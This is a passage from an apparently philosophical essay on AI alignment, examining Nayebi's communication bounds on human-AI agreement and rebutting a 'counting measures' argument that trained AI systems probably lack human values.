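In the proof, each agent holds a number that the others don't know, and the score depends on the sum. For one person and one AI system to agree on one task, one of them has to send at least

$$\log_2\frac{1-\delta}{2\varepsilon}$$

bits. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is about 5.6 bits. A million separate tasks would take 5.6 million bits, less than a megabyte. But if there is a separate task for every combination of a hundred yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ tasks, and nobody could send that much.

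The bound is again a worst case. Nayebi's hard tasks have nothing in common, so agreement on one doesn't help with the next, and every value of each hidden number is equally likely. This in effect recreates the equal weights under which nothing can be learned. Warnings about medicines and advice about tax, by contrast, share some features, and a pretrained model already contains a good deal of information about what people want from both. Vergara-Browne and colleagues needed only 4,358 bits to adapt a pretrained model to school mathematics.

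Nayebi also proves that rational agents with unlimited computing power can reach agreement with high probability, after a number of messages that grows in proportion to the number of possible states. His results suggest that agreement on everything would take a very large amount of resources, but they don't give the probability that a particular assistant, trained with a particular amount of resources, ends up close enough to H.

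### Counting the measures

Someone can accept that no single measure is obviously right and argue that the choice hardly matters.

1. There are many ways to spread weight over the values that an AI system might have.
2. Almost every measure that nobody built to favour human values gives them very little weight. Choosing goals at random by program length would do so, and so would giving a huge network random parameters.
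3. Training follows some measure, though we don't know which.
4. So a trained system probably lacks human values.

The reply is that "almost every" counts measures, and there are infinitely many of them. We would need a measure over measures, so Bertrand's puzzle comes back one level up. Pairing shows the problem. Take any measure μ and mix it equally with the measure δ_H that puts all its weight on H:

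$$\nu = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta_H$$

The new measure ν gives H at least half the weight, and different choices of μ produce different ν. So every measure has its own partner that favours H. We can just as easily give every measure a partner that puts nearly all its weight on L, the reading based on length.

A defender will object that ν is built to favour H, which the second step rules out. But the second step may rule out real training too. Nobody writes H into an assistant, yet its training measure depends on an enormous body of human writing and on many human grades. If that counts as building the measure to favour human values, the argument doesn't apply to assistants. Otherwise, the second step needs evidence about what this sort of training does, and examples of other measures can't provide it. For instance, almost any measure on strings of characters devised without English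 in mind gives English sentences next to no weight, but pretrained models write them constantly.

The defender can also drop the counting and use probabilities. There is a fact about which measure training follows, and someone who is unsure can average over the candidates:

$$P(\text{aligned}) = \sum_i p_i\,\mu_i(\text{aligned})$$

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that μᵢ is the right measure. Suppose four candidates give the aligned set a millionth of the weight and a fifth gives it 90%. If all five are equally likely, the answer is 18%. If experiments on training raise the fifth candidate's probability to 80%, the answer is 72%. This version is coherent, but its conclusion depends on evidence about training, not on how many of the listed measures give the aligned set very little weight.

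The reply shows that the argument doesn't prove alignment is improbable, but we can still say something about the probability, because some measures describe training better than others. Anyone deciding whether to release a system has to act as though the risk is above or below some level.

The argument is also right that a measure containing no information about people can't favour H except by luck. If it treats "serve people as they intend" like 999 other goals of the same form, H can have at most a thousandth of the weight. This is a good reason to expect bad values in a system found by searching random networks for raw ability. An assistant's training contains information about people, but it covers what wins their approval as well as what helps them, so we can't infer from the rarity of human values among all possible goals whether the assistant will follow A or H.
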